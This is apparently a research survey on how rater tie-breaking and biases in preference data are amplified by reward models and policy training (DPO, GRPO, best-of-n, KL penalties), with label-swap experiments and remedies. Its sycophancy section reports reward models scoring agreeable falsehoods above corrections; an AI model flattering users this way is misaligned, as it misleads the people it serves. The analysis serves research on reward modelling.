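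They reasonably conclude that developers with a limited budget should ask raters about pairs that are not too one-sided. One of the eight selection methods they compared picks the pairs whose predicted outcome is closest to 50%. Their preferred method also prioritizes pairs that differ in as many respects as possible, whether or not those respects matter for quality. A tie between a bulleted answer and a prose one could score very well on both criteria. If raters break ties at random, choosing such pairs is an efficient way to establish that lists deserve no reward, but if raters lean towards lists, the method fills the dataset with the pairs where that leaning has the most influence.

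### Pairs that only look equal

Another drawback of selecting evenly split pairs is that some of them may not be ties. Xing explains that raters might divide evenly because the answers are close in quality or because they differ in a way that raters fail to notice. If the prose answer about the bicycle recommended a dangerously wrong way to test the brakes, the pair would be strict, but raters who know nothing about brakes might still choose each answer half the time.

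Xing models this by multiplying the difference in quality by how much attention raters give it. If they give it none, their choices are fair coin flips and contain no information about quality. When attention is low, the information in each label is proportional to the square of attention, so if raters give half as much, a developer needs about four times as many labels to find out which answer is better.

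Raters can notice a list without effort, but they need time and knowledge to check advice about brakes. Labels on evenly split pairs can therefore be strong evidence of how raters respond to layout but almost useless for learning which answer is correct. A developer who sees a 50–50 split cannot tell from the labels alone whether the two answers should get equal rewards.

### Swapping labels on purpose

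To test how reward models respond to random labels, Wu swapped the winner and loser in a randomly chosen 0%, 10%, 20%, 30% or 50% of the training pairs in Anthropic's data. Wu then trained DeBERTa (86 million parameters) and Gemma (two billion) reward models on the results. At 50%, the labels are as random as they would be if all 160,800 pairs were ties and raters broke every one at random.

The derivation predicts that a model trained on such data should learn almost nothing, and Wu found roughly this. The average margin fell to about zero. The model trained on unaltered data ranked 39% of test pairs correctly and with high confidence. With half of the labels swapped, that share dropped to almost nothing, while confident wrong predictions did not become more common. Wu also used the reward models to pick the best of 64 answers to each of 200 prompts, and judged the picks with the model trained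 on unaltered data. The coin-flip model's picks were no better than random ones.

Smaller amounts of swapping weakened the models' preferences without reversing most of them. Swapping 16% of the labels halved DeBERTa's average margin, and swapping 33% halved Gemma's. Accuracy fell by only 0.9 percentage points with 10% of labels swapped and by 4.5 points with 30%. For example, if annotators choose the list in 70% of ties and 30% of the labels are swapped at random, the list is still preferred in 58%. The weight on lists drops from 0.85 to 0.32 but stays positive, so the model still ranks the same answer first.

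One result does not fit the simple derivation. Wu reports that the correlation between an answer's length and its score rose from 0.16 with unaltered labels to 0.39 with half of them swapped, and concludes that a model trained on pure noise orders answers by length. But the 0.16 is a Pearson correlation, which measures how closely scores rise in a straight line with length, while the 0.39 is a Spearman correlation, which depends only on the order of the answers. The Pearson correlations are 0.16, 0.22, 0.22 and 0.29 for swaps of 0% to 30%, and 0.15 at 50%.

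The rank correlation of 0.39 is therefore weaker evidence of a reward for length than it seems. When half of the labels are random swaps, the scores cluster near zero, and a rank correlation ignores how small the gaps between them are. The order of the scores could partly reflect how the network happened to respond to length before training. That order would still matter to a developer who uses the scores only to pick the top answer.

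The rise in the correlation with length from 0.16 to 0.29 is harder to dismiss. In a model with fixed features, random swaps should shrink all the weights by a similar factor and leave the correlation about the same. Instead it nearly doubled, which suggests that noise interferes more with learning subtle features, such as whether the advice is correct, than with learning obvious ones. If so, random tie-breaking could increase a reward model's reliance on length even when the choices between tied answers don't favour long ones. But Wu's swaps also turned correct labels on strict pairs into wrong ones, which random tie-breaking does not do.

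Wu then swapped 30% of the labels, choosing which ones by margin. Swapping the highest-margin pairs left the reward signal largely intact, but swapping the lowest-margin pairs nearly destroyed it in both kinds of model. Swapping the lowest-margin pairs reversed DeBERTa's preference on 40% of test pairs, almost as many as the 44% reversed by randomizing every label. Swapping the highest-margin pairs reversed 23%.

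Since swapping the labels of the low-margin pairs had an effect, many of those labels must have followed a pattern. If the pairs had all been ties that raters broke at random, the swap would have changed nothing, because reversing a fair coin flip gives another fair coin flip. Some were presumably near-ties or strict pairs in which raters recognised the better answer more often than not. Others may have been ties that raters broke consistently, in which case the swap would have turned a reward for lists or length into a penalty. The effect of the swap therefore doesn't prove that ties are dangerous, even though ties ought to have low margins.

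The size of the effect is still puzzling. Reversing labels should do far more damage when it turns a 95–5 split in favor of the better answer into 5–95 than when it turns 60–40 into 40–60. Wu found the opposite and does not explain how the margins were calculated. Until someone repeats the experiment with margins based on several raters' votes on each pair, the result is better evidence that low-margin labels contain a pattern than that they matter more than other labels.

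## How policy training enlarges a small preference between equal answers

If raters choose the list in 70% of ties, the reward model learns to give a list a bonus of 0.85 points. The finished language model may then write lists in nearly all cases where a list and prose would serve equally well, rather than in about 70% of them, because the last stage of training rewards high scores instead of matching how often raters chose each layout.

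### From a bonus to a habit

As in the derivation of DPO, the best policy gives each answer a probability proportional to π_ref(y|x) · exp(r(x, y)/β). *On-Policy Self-Distillation with Sampled Demonstrations Reduces Output Diversity* (2026) includes a short proof. At the optimum, r − β log(π/π_ref) has the same value for every answer, since otherwise shifting probability from one answer to another would improve the policy. If a bulleted answer's reward is w higher than that of an equally good prose answer, its log-probability must therefore rise by w/β relative to the prose answer's, which multiplies its odds against the prose answer by exp(w/β).

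Suppose the reference model uses a list in 20% of its equally good answers, odds of one to four. With w = 0.85 and β = 0.5, the odds grow by a factor of 5.5 and the share of lists rises to 58%. With β = 0.1, the odds grow by a factor of about 4,900 and the share rises to 99.9%. The table gives the final share for three bonuses and three settings of β.

| Bonus for a list | β = 0.5 | β = 0.1 | β = 0.02 |
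|---|---|---|---|
| 0.04 | 21% | 27% | 65% |
| 0.41 (lists win 60% of ties) | 36% | 94% | over 99.9% |
| 0.85 (lists win 70% of ties) | 58% | 99.9% | over 99.9% |

After 10,000 ties, random tie-breaking is unlikely to produce a bonus much larger than 0.04. A bonus of that size has a negligible effect at β = 0.5, but at 0.02, the value OpenAI used for InstructGPT, it would more than triple the share of answers written as lists. So the amount of data needed for arbitrary choices to cancel out depends on how hard the developer later optimises against the reward model's scores.

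The figures in the table describe the ideal end point of training and are not a forecast. Real training usually stops earlier, and a network can't easily change how often it writes lists without changing anything else. *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy* (Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia, 2026) notes that the usual algorithms approximate this optimum only near convergence and with a sufficiently flexible model.

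The KL penalty does little to discourage lists because switching to them adds little KL divergence. Going from 20% lists to 100% adds at most ln(1/0.2), or 1.61. At β = 0.1, that raises the penalty by 0.16 points, while the average reward rises by 0.68. At β = 0.5, the penalty for the same change would be 0.80 points, which is more than the gain in reward, so the policy stops partway. A model that can't give better advice about checking a bicycle chain can still raise its reward by adding bullets.

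DPO has the same effect without a separate reward model. Because its reward margin is β times a difference in log-probabilities, the odds of a list grow by a factor of (p/(1 − p))^(1/β), where p is the share of ties that lists win. If raters split 70–30 in favor of lists and β = 0.1, that factor is (7/3)^10, or about 4,800. Only at β = 1 would the factor be 7/3, which would raise the share of lists from 20% to 37%.

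### Why it matters most where quality is level

A bonus of 0.85 for bullets doesn't make up for content that scores three points lower. At β = 0.1, training makes such a bulleted answer about two billion times less likely relative to the better prose answer. The bonus determines which answer training favors only when the difference in quality is smaller than the bonus.

But such cases are far more common for a policy than for a rater. A rater sees two answers, and one may be clearly better. The policy can choose among all the answers it can write, and for most prompts it can put the same content in a list or in prose. Once training has made bad answers rare, most of the remaining ones are about equally good, and the bonus determines which of them training favors. A preference that raters showed only on ties can therefore change the layout of answers even to prompts where the raters never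 saw a tie.

GX-Chen, Prakash and colleagues (2026), in *KL-Regularized Reinforcement Learning is Designed to Mode Collapse*, stress that linear differences in reward become exponential differences in probability. They also point out that answers with exactly equal rewards keep the ratio they had in the reference model, whatever the value of β. They see this as a defect, because good answers that the reference model rarely gives stay rare. For ties it is reassuring, because a list bonus of exactly zero leaves lists at 20%.

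Without a KL penalty, nothing stops the drift, and any positive bonus for lists would eventually take them to 100% of answers. *Expected Return Causes Outcome-Level Mode Collapse in Reinforcement Learning* (2026) traces the pressure to the goal of maximising expected reward itself, which the penalty "merely opposes".

How far a feature spreads also depends on how common it is to begin with. Shapira and colleagues prove that the change in a feature's share is proportional to p(1 − p), where p is now its share under the reference model, so a feature that the model never uses cannot spread. A rare feature can still become common under strong optimisation, though. With a bonus of 0.85, a phrase found in one answer in 1,000 would rise only to about 0.5% at β = 0.5 but to 83% at β = 0.1. In practice, reaching 83% might take a long time, because training can reward the phrase only when the model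 happens to produce it.

Their theorem also implies that auditors can't always use average scores to predict whether a feature will spread. Under weak optimisation, a feature spreads if answers that have it score higher on average. Under strong optimisation, a few answers with very high scores can make a feature spread even though answers with it usually score lower.

### Methods that ignore the size of the bonus

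In the formula with β, a smaller bonus at least does less harm. Some widely used methods remove even that protection.

Best-of-n selection draws n answers from a model and keeps the one with the highest score. Suppose 20% of the model's answers contain lists, and the answers' scores are equal except for a bonus for lists. An answer with a list is then selected whenever at least one of the n answers contains one, which has probability 1 − 0.8^n, or 59% for n = 4 and 97% for n = 16. These probabilities are the same whether the bonus is 0.001 or 0.85. Real scores also vary for other reasons, so a bonus as small as 0.001 would usually not determine which answer is selected. However, the bonus only has to be large relative to those other differences, which may be small among tied answers.

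Group relative policy optimization (GRPO), a common reinforcement learning method, can have a similar effect. It samples a group of answers to one prompt, subtracts the group's average reward from each answer's reward, and in its standard form divides the result by the group's standard deviation. The result, called the advantage, determines how strongly training pushes each answer up or down. Suppose seven of eight answers have the same reward and the eighth scores slightly higher. *Many Right Answers, One Training Example* (2026) shows that the eighth gets an advantage of 2.47 and the others get −0.35, the same as if the eighth were the only correct answer in the group. The size of the difference cancels out when GRPO divides by the standard deviation, except for the effect of a small constant that developers sometimes add to avoid dividing by zero.

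*Jointly Reinforcing Diversity and Quality in Language Model Generations* (2025) tested the obvious remedy of skipping the division. This improved the quality and variety of the answers with a Bradley–Terry reward model, but made little difference when the rewards were sparse and free of noise. Image generators have the same problem, which *Pref-GRPO* (2025) calls "illusory advantage". Similar images get nearly identical scores, and normalization turns the tiny gaps between them into large updates.

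### An experiment with lists

Zhang, Xiong and colleagues (2024), in *From Lists to Emojis*, traced how a preference for lists in the training data affected the policy. They started with 71,600 pairs from a public dataset in which one answer had scored clearly higher, and removed the pairs that contained lists. Then they paired answers that had lists with copies that didn't, and added some of these pairs to the training data, always labelling the version with the list as the winner. The added pairs are close to true ties that are always broken the same way, although removing a list may sometimes have made an answer harder to read.

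The reward model trained without the added pairs chose the list in 51% of 200 similar test pairs. Adding pairs equal to 0.14% of the data raised this to 71.5%, and adding 0.7% raised it to 77.5%. Doubling the added pairs to 1.4% raised it by only two more points. A tiny share of consistently labelled ties was enough to shift the model's preference, probably because no other pairs contradicted them.

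The researchers then trained policies against several of these reward models. DPO with a β of 0.1 made lists and bold type more common in every case, even with the reward model that had shown almost no preference for lists. Training might have enlarged a very small preference, but answers with lists may also have scored higher for other reasons, such as more complete content. Methods that keep sampling and scoring new answers during training produced more of the favoured formatting than a single round of DPO. One of these methods ran three rounds of DPO and replaced the reference model with the latest policy after each. Its first round used a third of the prompts and produced about as much of the formatting as ordinary DPO did with all of them.

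### Familiar wording and mode collapse

Conventional wording is harder to spot than lists, and it may be a more general tie-breaker. A chatbot asked five times for a joke about coffee may give the same joke each time. Researchers call this mode collapse, which means the model keeps returning to a few answers although many others would do as well. In an example from *Verbalized Sampling* (Zhang, Yu and colleagues, 2025), a model asked to name a US state answered California 95% of the time and Texas nearly all the rest, although every state is an equally correct answer.

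They blame typicality bias, the liking for familiar phrasing, and model it by splitting the reward into two main parts:

r(x, y) = r_true(x, y) + α log π_ref(y|x).

The first part is how good the answer really is. The second is a bonus for text that the reference model, here a base model trained only to predict text, finds probable. Putting this reward into the formula for the best policy gives

π(y|x) ∝ π_ref(y|x)^γ · exp(r_true(x, y)/β), where γ = 1 + α/β.

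Among equally good answers the last factor is constant, so the policy raises the reference model's probabilities to the power γ and rescales them. If the reference model tells four equally funny jokes 40%, 30%, 20% and 10% of the time, then with γ = 5 these shares become 79%, 19%, 2.5% and 0.1%. A general preference for probable text is enough to favour the first joke, even if nobody prefers that joke in particular.

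To estimate α, Zhang, Yu and colleagues used HelpSteer, a dataset in which raters scored answers for correctness and overall helpfulness. In 6,874 pairs of answers to the same prompt with equal correctness scores, the answer to which a base model gave the higher probability also tended to have the higher helpfulness score. The estimates of α were 0.57 with Llama 3.1 405B as the base model and 0.65 with GLM 4.5, both far too large to be chance. An answer was 17 to 19 percentage points more likely to have the higher helpfulness score when the difference in probability was one standard deviation above zero than when it was one below.

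The pattern is real, but it is weaker evidence about ties than it seems. HelpSteer's raters scored each answer individually rather than choosing a winner, so the preference is not specific to forced choice, and adding an "equal" option would probably not remove it. The regression also requires a winner in each pair, so it presumably excluded pairs with equal helpfulness scores. If so, the estimates describe only answers that raters scored differently.

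Two correct answers can also differ in clarity, completeness and tone. A rambling or garbled answer is likely to be both less helpful and less probable, so some of α could be a reasonable preference for good writing. The team found a similar tendency in four other datasets, where they did not match pairs on quality at all. The preferred answer was the more probable one in 52% to 62% of those pairs, depending on the dataset and the base model.

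The biggest problem is that these estimates don't show an effect large enough to explain the same joke five times in a row. The formula for γ uses the log-probability of the whole answer, but the researchers estimated α from the average per token (a word or piece of a word). Putting 0.57 into the formula without converting it, with β = 0.1, gives γ = 6.7, which would make almost any model repeat itself. For answers of 200 tokens, however, a difference of one in the average is a difference of 200 in the total, so the matching α is 0.57/200, or about 0.003, which gives γ = 1.03. For a 20-token joke, γ would be about 1.3. The argument that a preference for familiar text narrows a model's answers still holds, but the estimates don't show that it narrows them this much.

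### Other causes of narrow answers

In *Where does output diversity collapse in post-training?*, Karouzos, Tan and Aletras (2026) compared copies of Olmo 3 saved after each stage of training to measure when models lose variety. They sampled 16 answers per prompt on 15 tasks and calculated how much the answers differed in meaning. The version trained to reason before answering lost 62% of the base model's variety in supervised fine-tuning, where it imitated the outputs of two other models, and 4% in DPO. The version trained to answer directly lost 38% in fine-tuning and 23% in DPO.

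DPO could not have removed much variety from the reasoning model, which had little left. Still, human typicality bias can hardly have directly caused most of the loss, because most of it came before any preference training, and the reasoning model's DPO pairs were of the kind in which a stronger model's answer wins automatically. Part of the loss was desirable because wrong answers had disappeared. When Karouzos and colleagues counted only correct answers, 38% of the drop remained on one coding benchmark, compared with 83% on a test of following instructions. Training does not always reduce variety. *Fine-Tuning Fixes Mode Collapse and Over-Dispersion in LLMs* (2026) found that some models' answers vary too much for the task, and that fine-tuning can correct either too much or too little variety.

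Preference training could still have influenced Olmo's writing indirectly. If it had made the two teacher models' writing conventional, Olmo would have picked up that habit by imitating them. AI judges could also pass on such habits if they favored conventional writing. The evidence for this from 2026 is mixed.

In a blind test, *The Limits of Automatic Evaluation of Creativity in Large Language Models* (2026) had a language model rate stories by people and by AI. The model gave the AI stories perfect marks on several dimensions, including originality, but human raters did not agree with those marks. This suggests that the model favours AI prose, though the stories differed in much more than predictability. In *One Bias After Another*, Fein, Lamparth and colleagues (2026) tested whether five reward models favour text to which a particular language model assigns a higher probability than other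 models do. The correlations averaged only about 0.1 in absolute value but reached 0.2 to 0.4 for individual language models, some positive and some negative. Because the measure subtracts what most models rate as probable, it captures a preference for a particular model's style and provides little evidence about a preference for conventional text in general.

Nik Khah and Bahreini (2026), in *Is the Judge Its Twin?*, came closest to testing the whole idea. They followed two families of seven-billion-parameter models through training, both as writers of short stories and as judges of them. The stories became more predictable. Their surprise per token, measured with a base model from another family, fell by 7% to 9% in one family and about 24% in the other. When the trained models judged which story was better, their preference for the more predictable one hardly changed. The best estimate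 of the increase was under one percentage point for every judge, and the data rule out an increase of much more than five points even for the most unequal pairs. Training made some judges favour longer stories instead. The study covered only small models and ten writing prompts, so the result may not hold for the much larger models that developers use as judges.

The same researchers tried and failed to build the pairs that a proper test would need, with stories equal in quality but different in predictability. When they raised the sampling temperature, which makes a model choose less likely words, the stories became less predictable but also less coherent. One story contradicted itself about whether a river was on a map. The two researchers read eight pairs blind and judged the more predictable story better in six. When human raters prefer the more familiar text, they may often be choosing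 the better one, as the researchers did.

### The goblins

An incidental feature grew in ChatGPT, a deployed product. According to OpenAI's *Where the goblins came from* (2026), use of "goblin" in ChatGPT's answers rose by 175% after the launch of GPT-5.1, and use of "gremlin" by 52%. The models were using these creatures in metaphors. One such metaphor is harmless and perhaps charming, which is partly why nobody was alarmed at first. OpenAI investigated again when usage jumped with GPT-5.4.

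An optional "Nerdy" personality, whose instructions asked for playful language, accounted for 2.5% of ChatGPT's responses but 66.7% of the mentions of goblins, nearly 80 times as many per response as elsewhere. OpenAI then compared answers to the same tasks with and without the creature words. The reward meant to encourage the Nerdy style was higher for the answers with creature words in 76.2% of the datasets examined.

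That reward applied only when the Nerdy instructions were present, but mentions of goblins rose during training by nearly the same proportion with and without them. GPT-5.5 never launched with the Nerdy personality but still mentioned goblins more than GPT-5.4 did.

OpenAI retired the personality in March 2026, removed the reward and filtered creature words out of the training data. GPT-5.5 had already started training by then, so the company added an instruction against mentioning goblins to the prompt of its coding agent, Codex.

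The case shows that training can enlarge an incidental feature and spread it beyond the setting where it was rewarded. It doesn't show that ties were the source, because OpenAI traces the habit to the reward for a playful style and does not mention human raters choosing between equally good answers. If the user had asked for a nerdy mentor, mentioning a goblin may even have been a fair example of the style the reward was meant to encourage.

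### When answers become training data

OpenAI also describes a feedback loop. Training rewards a playful style, and some of the rewarded answers mention goblins. The model then mentions goblins more often, and developers use some of its answers as examples for supervised fine-tuning, which makes it even more likely to mention them. The fine-tuning data for GPT-5.5 contained many mentions of goblins, along with raccoons, trolls, ogres and pigeons.

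Reusing a policy's answers to train later models can enlarge the preference further. The KL penalty holds a policy near its reference model, but a model that has learned to imitate the last policy's answers is a new reference model that already has the habit. Suppose that lists win 60% of ties, β is a cautious 0.5, the reward model gives lists the same bonus every time, and each new project starts from a model that reproduces the previous one's share of lists. Under the formula for the best policy, that share rises from 20% to 36%, then 56%, 74% and 86%. The penalty is just as strong in every round, but each new reference model uses more lists. Replacing the reference model after each round of DPO, as Zhang, Xiong and colleagues did, has the same effect within a single project.

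Imitation can also spread a habit without any reward for it. In *Character-Name Concentration in LLM Fiction*, Mozo Quesada, Gálvez Rojas and López Valverde (2026) had 20 language models write stories in four languages. The models kept using a few names, such as Elara and Elias, although there is seldom a reason to prefer one plausible name to another. Two characters drawn at random from one model's ordinary output shared a name 7.3% of the time on average. Forbidding the common names mostly led the models to overuse others. The paper cites earlier work by Hamilton and Mimno, who traced one recurring pattern, a character called Elias and a lighthouse, to 3,053 stories in the data used to train an open model after its initial pretraining. Finding such a habit in a model therefore doesn't show that raters preferred it, since it may have come from the example answers.

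Reuse also makes a habit harder to correct with new preference data. When 20% of a model's answers have lists, 32% of random pairs contain one answer with a list and one without, so raters get many chances to show that they have no preference between the two. When 99.9% have lists, only about 0.2% of pairs differ this way, or about 20 of every 10,000 new pairs, and not all of those would be ties.

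## Telling tie-breaking apart from systematic rater error

*Bias Fitting to Mitigate Length Bias of Reward Model in RLHF* (2025) uses a preference dataset in which the longer answer wins 58% of comparisons. A developer could respond by correcting the labels, retraining the raters or leaving the data alone, and the right choice depends on why longer answers win. Longer answers may be better more often. If quality doesn't explain the labels, there are four other possibilities.

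In tie-breaking, two answers are equally good and the rater picks one for an incidental feature, such as choosing a bulleted answer about buying a used bicycle over a prose one. In systematic rater error, one answer is worse but raters regularly choose it. For example, they might prefer dangerous advice about testing the brakes because it sounds more expert. Raters can also differ in taste. When the instructions don't specify whether completeness or brevity matters more, one rater might want the full page that mentions the register of stolen bicycles, while another wants the short list. Raters can also make random slips, such as hitting the wrong button, which favour neither answer in the long run.

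Chew, Eckman and colleagues (2026), in *From Ground Truth to Measurement*, similarly divide labelling error into the effects of the item's difficulty, the rater's lasting tendencies and passing conditions such as fatigue. A second label from the same rater can expose fatigue, and a label from another rater can expose a personal tendency. But when all raters lean the same way, comparing their labels doesn't reveal whether they share a tie-breaker or a mistake, so we need independent evidence about which answer is better.

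### When raters prefer a falsehood

Raters sometimes prefer a false answer that agrees with the user to a true one that corrects them. Sharma, Tong and colleagues (2023), in *Towards Understanding Sycophancy in Language Models*, collected 266 misconceptions, such as the belief that the Earth would be uninhabitable if it were ten feet closer to the Sun. In each prompt, a user stated the misconception and asked for a comment. Five crowdworkers without internet access then judged each pair of answers, one that agreed persuasively with the user and one that corrected the user and explained why. They usually chose the correction, but less reliably when the misconception was harder to recognise. One answer in each pair is false, so these are strict pairs, and a vote for the agreeable answer is an error rather than a way of breaking a tie.

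The reward model for Claude 2, an early Anthropic model, made the same mistake. It scored the agreeable answer above a bare correction 95% of the time, though some of that could be a reasonable preference for detail. When the correction included an explanation, the reward model still scored the agreeable answer higher for 45% of the hardest misconceptions. The researchers chose each agreeable answer as the best of 4,096 attempts, so the 45% applies to unusually persuasive falsehoods.

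Existing labels are much harder to interpret. Sharma and colleagues took 15,000 pairs of answers from Anthropic's data, had GPT-4 compare the answers in each pair on 23 features, and fitted a logistic regression to predict the winners. Agreement with the user's beliefs was one of the most predictive features, but no single feature changed an answer's chance of winning by more than about six percentage points. Either weak tie-breaking or occasional rater errors could produce an effect of that size, and the regression does not separate pairs where both answers were accurate from pairs where the agreeing answer was wrong.

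*From Preference Data to Personalization* (Bhattacharjee, Sheynin and colleagues, 2026) separates deserved agreement from undeserved agreement. A language model graded how agreeable each answer was and whether the user's claim deserved agreement. In Anthropic's data, the winner was more agreeable than the loser in 35.5% of pairs and less agreeable in 24.9%, a lead of 10.6 percentage points for the more agreeable answer, which won 59% of the pairs that differed. The lead was 14.5 points when the user made a valid factual claim but only 3.4 when the user made an invalid claim about morals or relationships, so these raters seem mostly to have rewarded appropriate agreement. On invalid claims of the same kind, the lead was 23.4 points in Chatbot Arena and −2.3 in Community Alignment, a dataset with raters from five countries. The 23.4 points are not a direct measure of error, because the more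 agreeable answer may have been better in some other respect, but agreeable answers seem to win for different reasons in different datasets.

### Four routes to 60%

Suppose longer answers win 60% of the comparisons in a dataset. In the first three cases below, length is unrelated to quality, so when one answer is better, it is longer half the time.

In case A, 40% of the pairs are ties, and raters choose the longer answer in 75% of them. Raters judge all the strict pairs correctly, and the longer answer is better in half of those. Longer answers therefore win 0.4 × 0.75 + 0.6 × 0.5 = 60% of the comparisons.

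In case B, there are no ties, but in 20% of pairs raters pick the longer answer regardless of quality. They judge the rest correctly, so they again pick the longer answer in 60% of pairs (0.2 + 0.8 × 0.5). Half of the length-based choices happen to be right, so 10% of all labels are wrong.

In case C, the answers in 40% of pairs differ only in how much detail they give. Three quarters of the raters want more detail and one quarter want less. Everyone agrees about the other pairs, so the sum is the same as in case A.

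In case D, the longer answer really is better in 60% of pairs, and raters always notice.

Random slips shrink a lead like this and can't create one. If raters hit the wrong button in 5% of pairs, a 60% share falls to 59%.

| Observation | A: tie-breaking | B: error | C: taste | D: quality |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Experts relabel the pairs and may answer "equal" | They call 40% equal and confirm the rest | They reverse 10%, all wins for the longer answer | They divide according to their own tastes | They confirm every label |
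| How often the longer answer wins when the shorter is better | 0% | 20% | 0% | 0% |
| How often a rater repeats her choice | 85% | 84% to 100% | 100% | 100% |
| What happens to the lean as the quality gap grows | It vanishes once raters see the gap | It lasts until the flaw is easy to spot | It shrinks gradually | There is no lean to explain |

Hosking, Blunsom and Bartolo (2023), in *Human Feedback is not Gold Standard*, used relabelling to find a systematic error. Crowdworkers marked whether answers contained various kinds of error, and the researchers carefully checked 300 examples of each kind. The crowdworkers missed many factual errors, especially in answers with an assertive tone. They reported more factual errors in cautious answers than in ordinary ones, although the researchers found fewer in the cautious answers. Inattention is an unlikely explanation, because crowdworkers gave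 lower ratings to trap answers, which were written for a different prompt, over 97% of the time. The researchers knew what they were testing, so their labels weren't perfectly neutral.

The second row of the table depends on having enough pairs in which the worse answer has more of the feature. Kobalczyk and van der Schaar (2025) point out in *Preference Learning for AI Alignment* that complete answers are rarely succinct, and that no method can separate the effects of two features that always occur together. Dataset builders may have to write the pairs they need themselves. They could use the hard section of RM-Bench, a test for reward models, as a template. According to *Patterning in Practice* (2026), it pairs a correct answer with an incorrect one that is longer or more heavily formatted. Builders could mix similar pairs into the raters' ordinary work.

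How often a rater repeats her choices does little to show whether she is breaking ties or making systematic errors. In case A, a rater who decides afresh each time repeats her choice on 62.5% of ties (0.75² + 0.25²) and 85% of all pairs. In case B, a rater who is hasty on a random fifth of pairs repeats her choice 84% of the time, while one who lacks the relevant knowledge makes the same mistake every time. It helps to look at which choices change, because in case A they change only on ties and in case B only where the shorter answer is better.

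Having the same rater label a pair more than once distinguishes erratic tie-breaking from taste, which disagreement between raters cannot do. But if three quarters of the raters always break ties towards the longer answer and the rest always towards the shorter, their labels are identical to those in case C. The remaining difference is that only raters who really prefer detail would accept a small flaw to get it.

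Raters often change their minds. In *Memory-Aware Reward Modeling* (2026), ten people judged the same pairs again after three days. They preferred the same answer again 73.9% of the time when they had first called it "much better", and 58.6% of the time when they had called it "slightly better". Some of the changes may have been moves to a tie, because the scale included "about the same". The gap is what you would expect if many slight preferences were near-ties, but about a quarter of the strong preferences also changed, so slips must be common too.

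How raters read may also help identify near-ties. *Tracing How Annotators Think* (2025) found that raters disagreed more on pairs where they took longer paths through the text and looped back, and agreed more where they re-read passages. Looping back could reflect indecision, which fits a near-tie better than a firm difference of taste.

Psychologists who study perception have a similar problem. A person who calls a level picture tilted may see a tilt, or may see none and simply favour that answer. In *Decoupling sensory from decisional choice biases in perceptual decision making*, Linares, Aguilar-Lleyda and López-Moliner (2019) asked people whether a striped patch pointed up or down relative to an imagined mark, which was sometimes on the patch's right and sometimes on its left. Changing sides reverses the correct key for the same tilt, so people who saw a tilt switched keys, while people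 who favoured one key kept pressing it. Of 32 participants, 30 had a perceptual bias and 15 had a response bias, usually alongside a perceptual one.

A similar test for preference data would be to ask some raters which answer is *worse*. A rater who believes longer answers are better should then choose the shorter one, while a rater who clicks on whichever answer stands out may choose the longer one again.

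### Why raters disagree

In *Diverging Preferences*, Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2025) attribute most disagreement between raters to taste. They studied two datasets for which they had each rater's judgments. In MultiPref, four people compared each pair and could declare a tie. In HelpSteer2, three to five people scored each answer from 1 to 5, and the researchers inferred preferences from these scores. Raters favoured different answers in 39% of MultiPref pairs and 24% of HelpSteer2 pairs, excluding pairs where nobody had more than a slight preference.

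Three of the researchers then read 50 of these divided pairs from each dataset and assigned each pair one or more causes from a list of ten, which covered unclear tasks, style, refusals and errors. Length was the most common cause, at 38% in MultiPref and 44% in HelpSteer2. In one pair, the answers to a user asking whether a gold or a silver necklace makes a better gift were 356 and 53 words long. Format played a part in 20% and 32% of the pairs, unclear prompts in 20% and 22%, and mistakes in the answers in 14% and 24%. Zhang and colleagues conclude that individual preferences influence more than 75% of disagreements.

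The evidence doesn't fully support that conclusion, because the researchers inferred the causes of disagreement from the answers, without asking the raters or having them judge the pairs again. People might disagree about the necklace because some want more detail, or because they find the answers equally good and choose arbitrarily. The clearest evidence of taste comes from pairs in which raters *significantly* preferred opposite answers, which made up 11% of MultiPref and 15% of HelpSteer2. The milder disagreements could include many near-ties. A study of disagreements also can't measure how often all the raters make the same mistake.

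Zhang and colleagues also found that reward models score one answer clearly higher even when most raters call the pair a tie. They trained a Bradley–Terry model on the majority's choices in MultiPref. On pairs that most raters had called ties, the model gave the higher-scoring answer an average 66% chance of winning, compared with 79% on pairs with an agreed winner. Training on every individual label lowered these figures to 58% and 67%. The higher-scoring answer always gets at least 50%, so some excess over 50% is unavoidable. But Skywork-Reward-Gemma-2-27B, a leading public reward model at the time, averaged 76% on the agreed ties, which corresponds to a reward margin of about 1.15.

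Later work suggests that some apparent differences of taste are not preferences. Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues (2026), in *RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences*, examined 44 cases in which someone gave identical answers scores at least 15 points apart on a 100-point scale. They attributed 57% to "non-attitudes", responses from people who have no opinion to report. One person gave the greeting "Hi there! How can I help you today?" scores of 10, 50 and 100. They attributed another 32% to preferences that people construct on the spot. One person gave a neutral answer about whether Kanye West is a good role model scores of 87 and 54, perhaps because it seemed balanced one time and evasive the other. The researchers selected these cases for their inconsistency, so the 57% is not an estimate of how often raters lack a preference. The raters were also scoring answers, not making forced choices.

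Ghafouri and colleagues also describe a problem that repeat ratings cannot detect. One rater may take "helpful" to mean informative and another may take it to mean emotionally supportive. Each will rate consistently, so their disagreement will look like a difference in taste even though a vague instruction caused it.

In a different dataset, where people rated how harmful prompts were, the less consistent raters gave lower ratings, by 13 points out of 100 on average. Ghafouri and colleagues infer that inconsistency isn't symmetric noise. Ordinary carelessness might still explain the difference, because when a prompt deserves the maximum rating of 100, random answers can only lower its rating.

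In *Hidden Consensus*, Chua, Lee and colleagues (2026) let raters accept more than one answer. Twenty Malaysian participants marked three answers to each of 107 prompts as acceptable or not, with three people per prompt. For 79% of the prompts, a majority accepted at least two answers. That is close to chance, because participants accepted 65% of all answers, and accepting answers at random at that rate would give about 80%. Two answers can also both be acceptable without being equally good.

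In a clearer example from their data, software broke the ties. When the researchers reduced each prompt to a single winner, answer A won 57 times, B 36 times and C 14 times, although participants had accepted B most often. If participants had accepted answers at random and every tie had gone to the first answer listed, the counts would have been about 56, 31 and 19. The paper describes its tie-breaking rule only as "arbitrary or implementation-specific", but a rule that favors the first answer listed would explain most of A's lead.

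### What each remedy does

A remedy that works for one source of labels can do nothing for another, or make it worse.

| Remedy | Tie-breaking | Systematic error | Taste | Random slips |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| More data from the same raters | Removes chance imbalances, keeps a shared lean | Keeps it | Measures these raters' tastes more precisely | Averages them out |
| More raters | Averages out personal habits, keeps a shared lean | Keeps errors that all raters share | Represents more tastes | Averages them out |
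| Better experts | Finds real differences in some near-ties, leaves true ties | Removes much of it | Replaces users' tastes with experts' | Reduces them if experts take more care |
| Clearer instructions | Can supply a rule for ties | Helps if raters misunderstood the standard | Can settle which taste counts | Little effect |
| A tie option | Removes the ties that raters report | Little effect | Little effect on firm preferences | Little effect |

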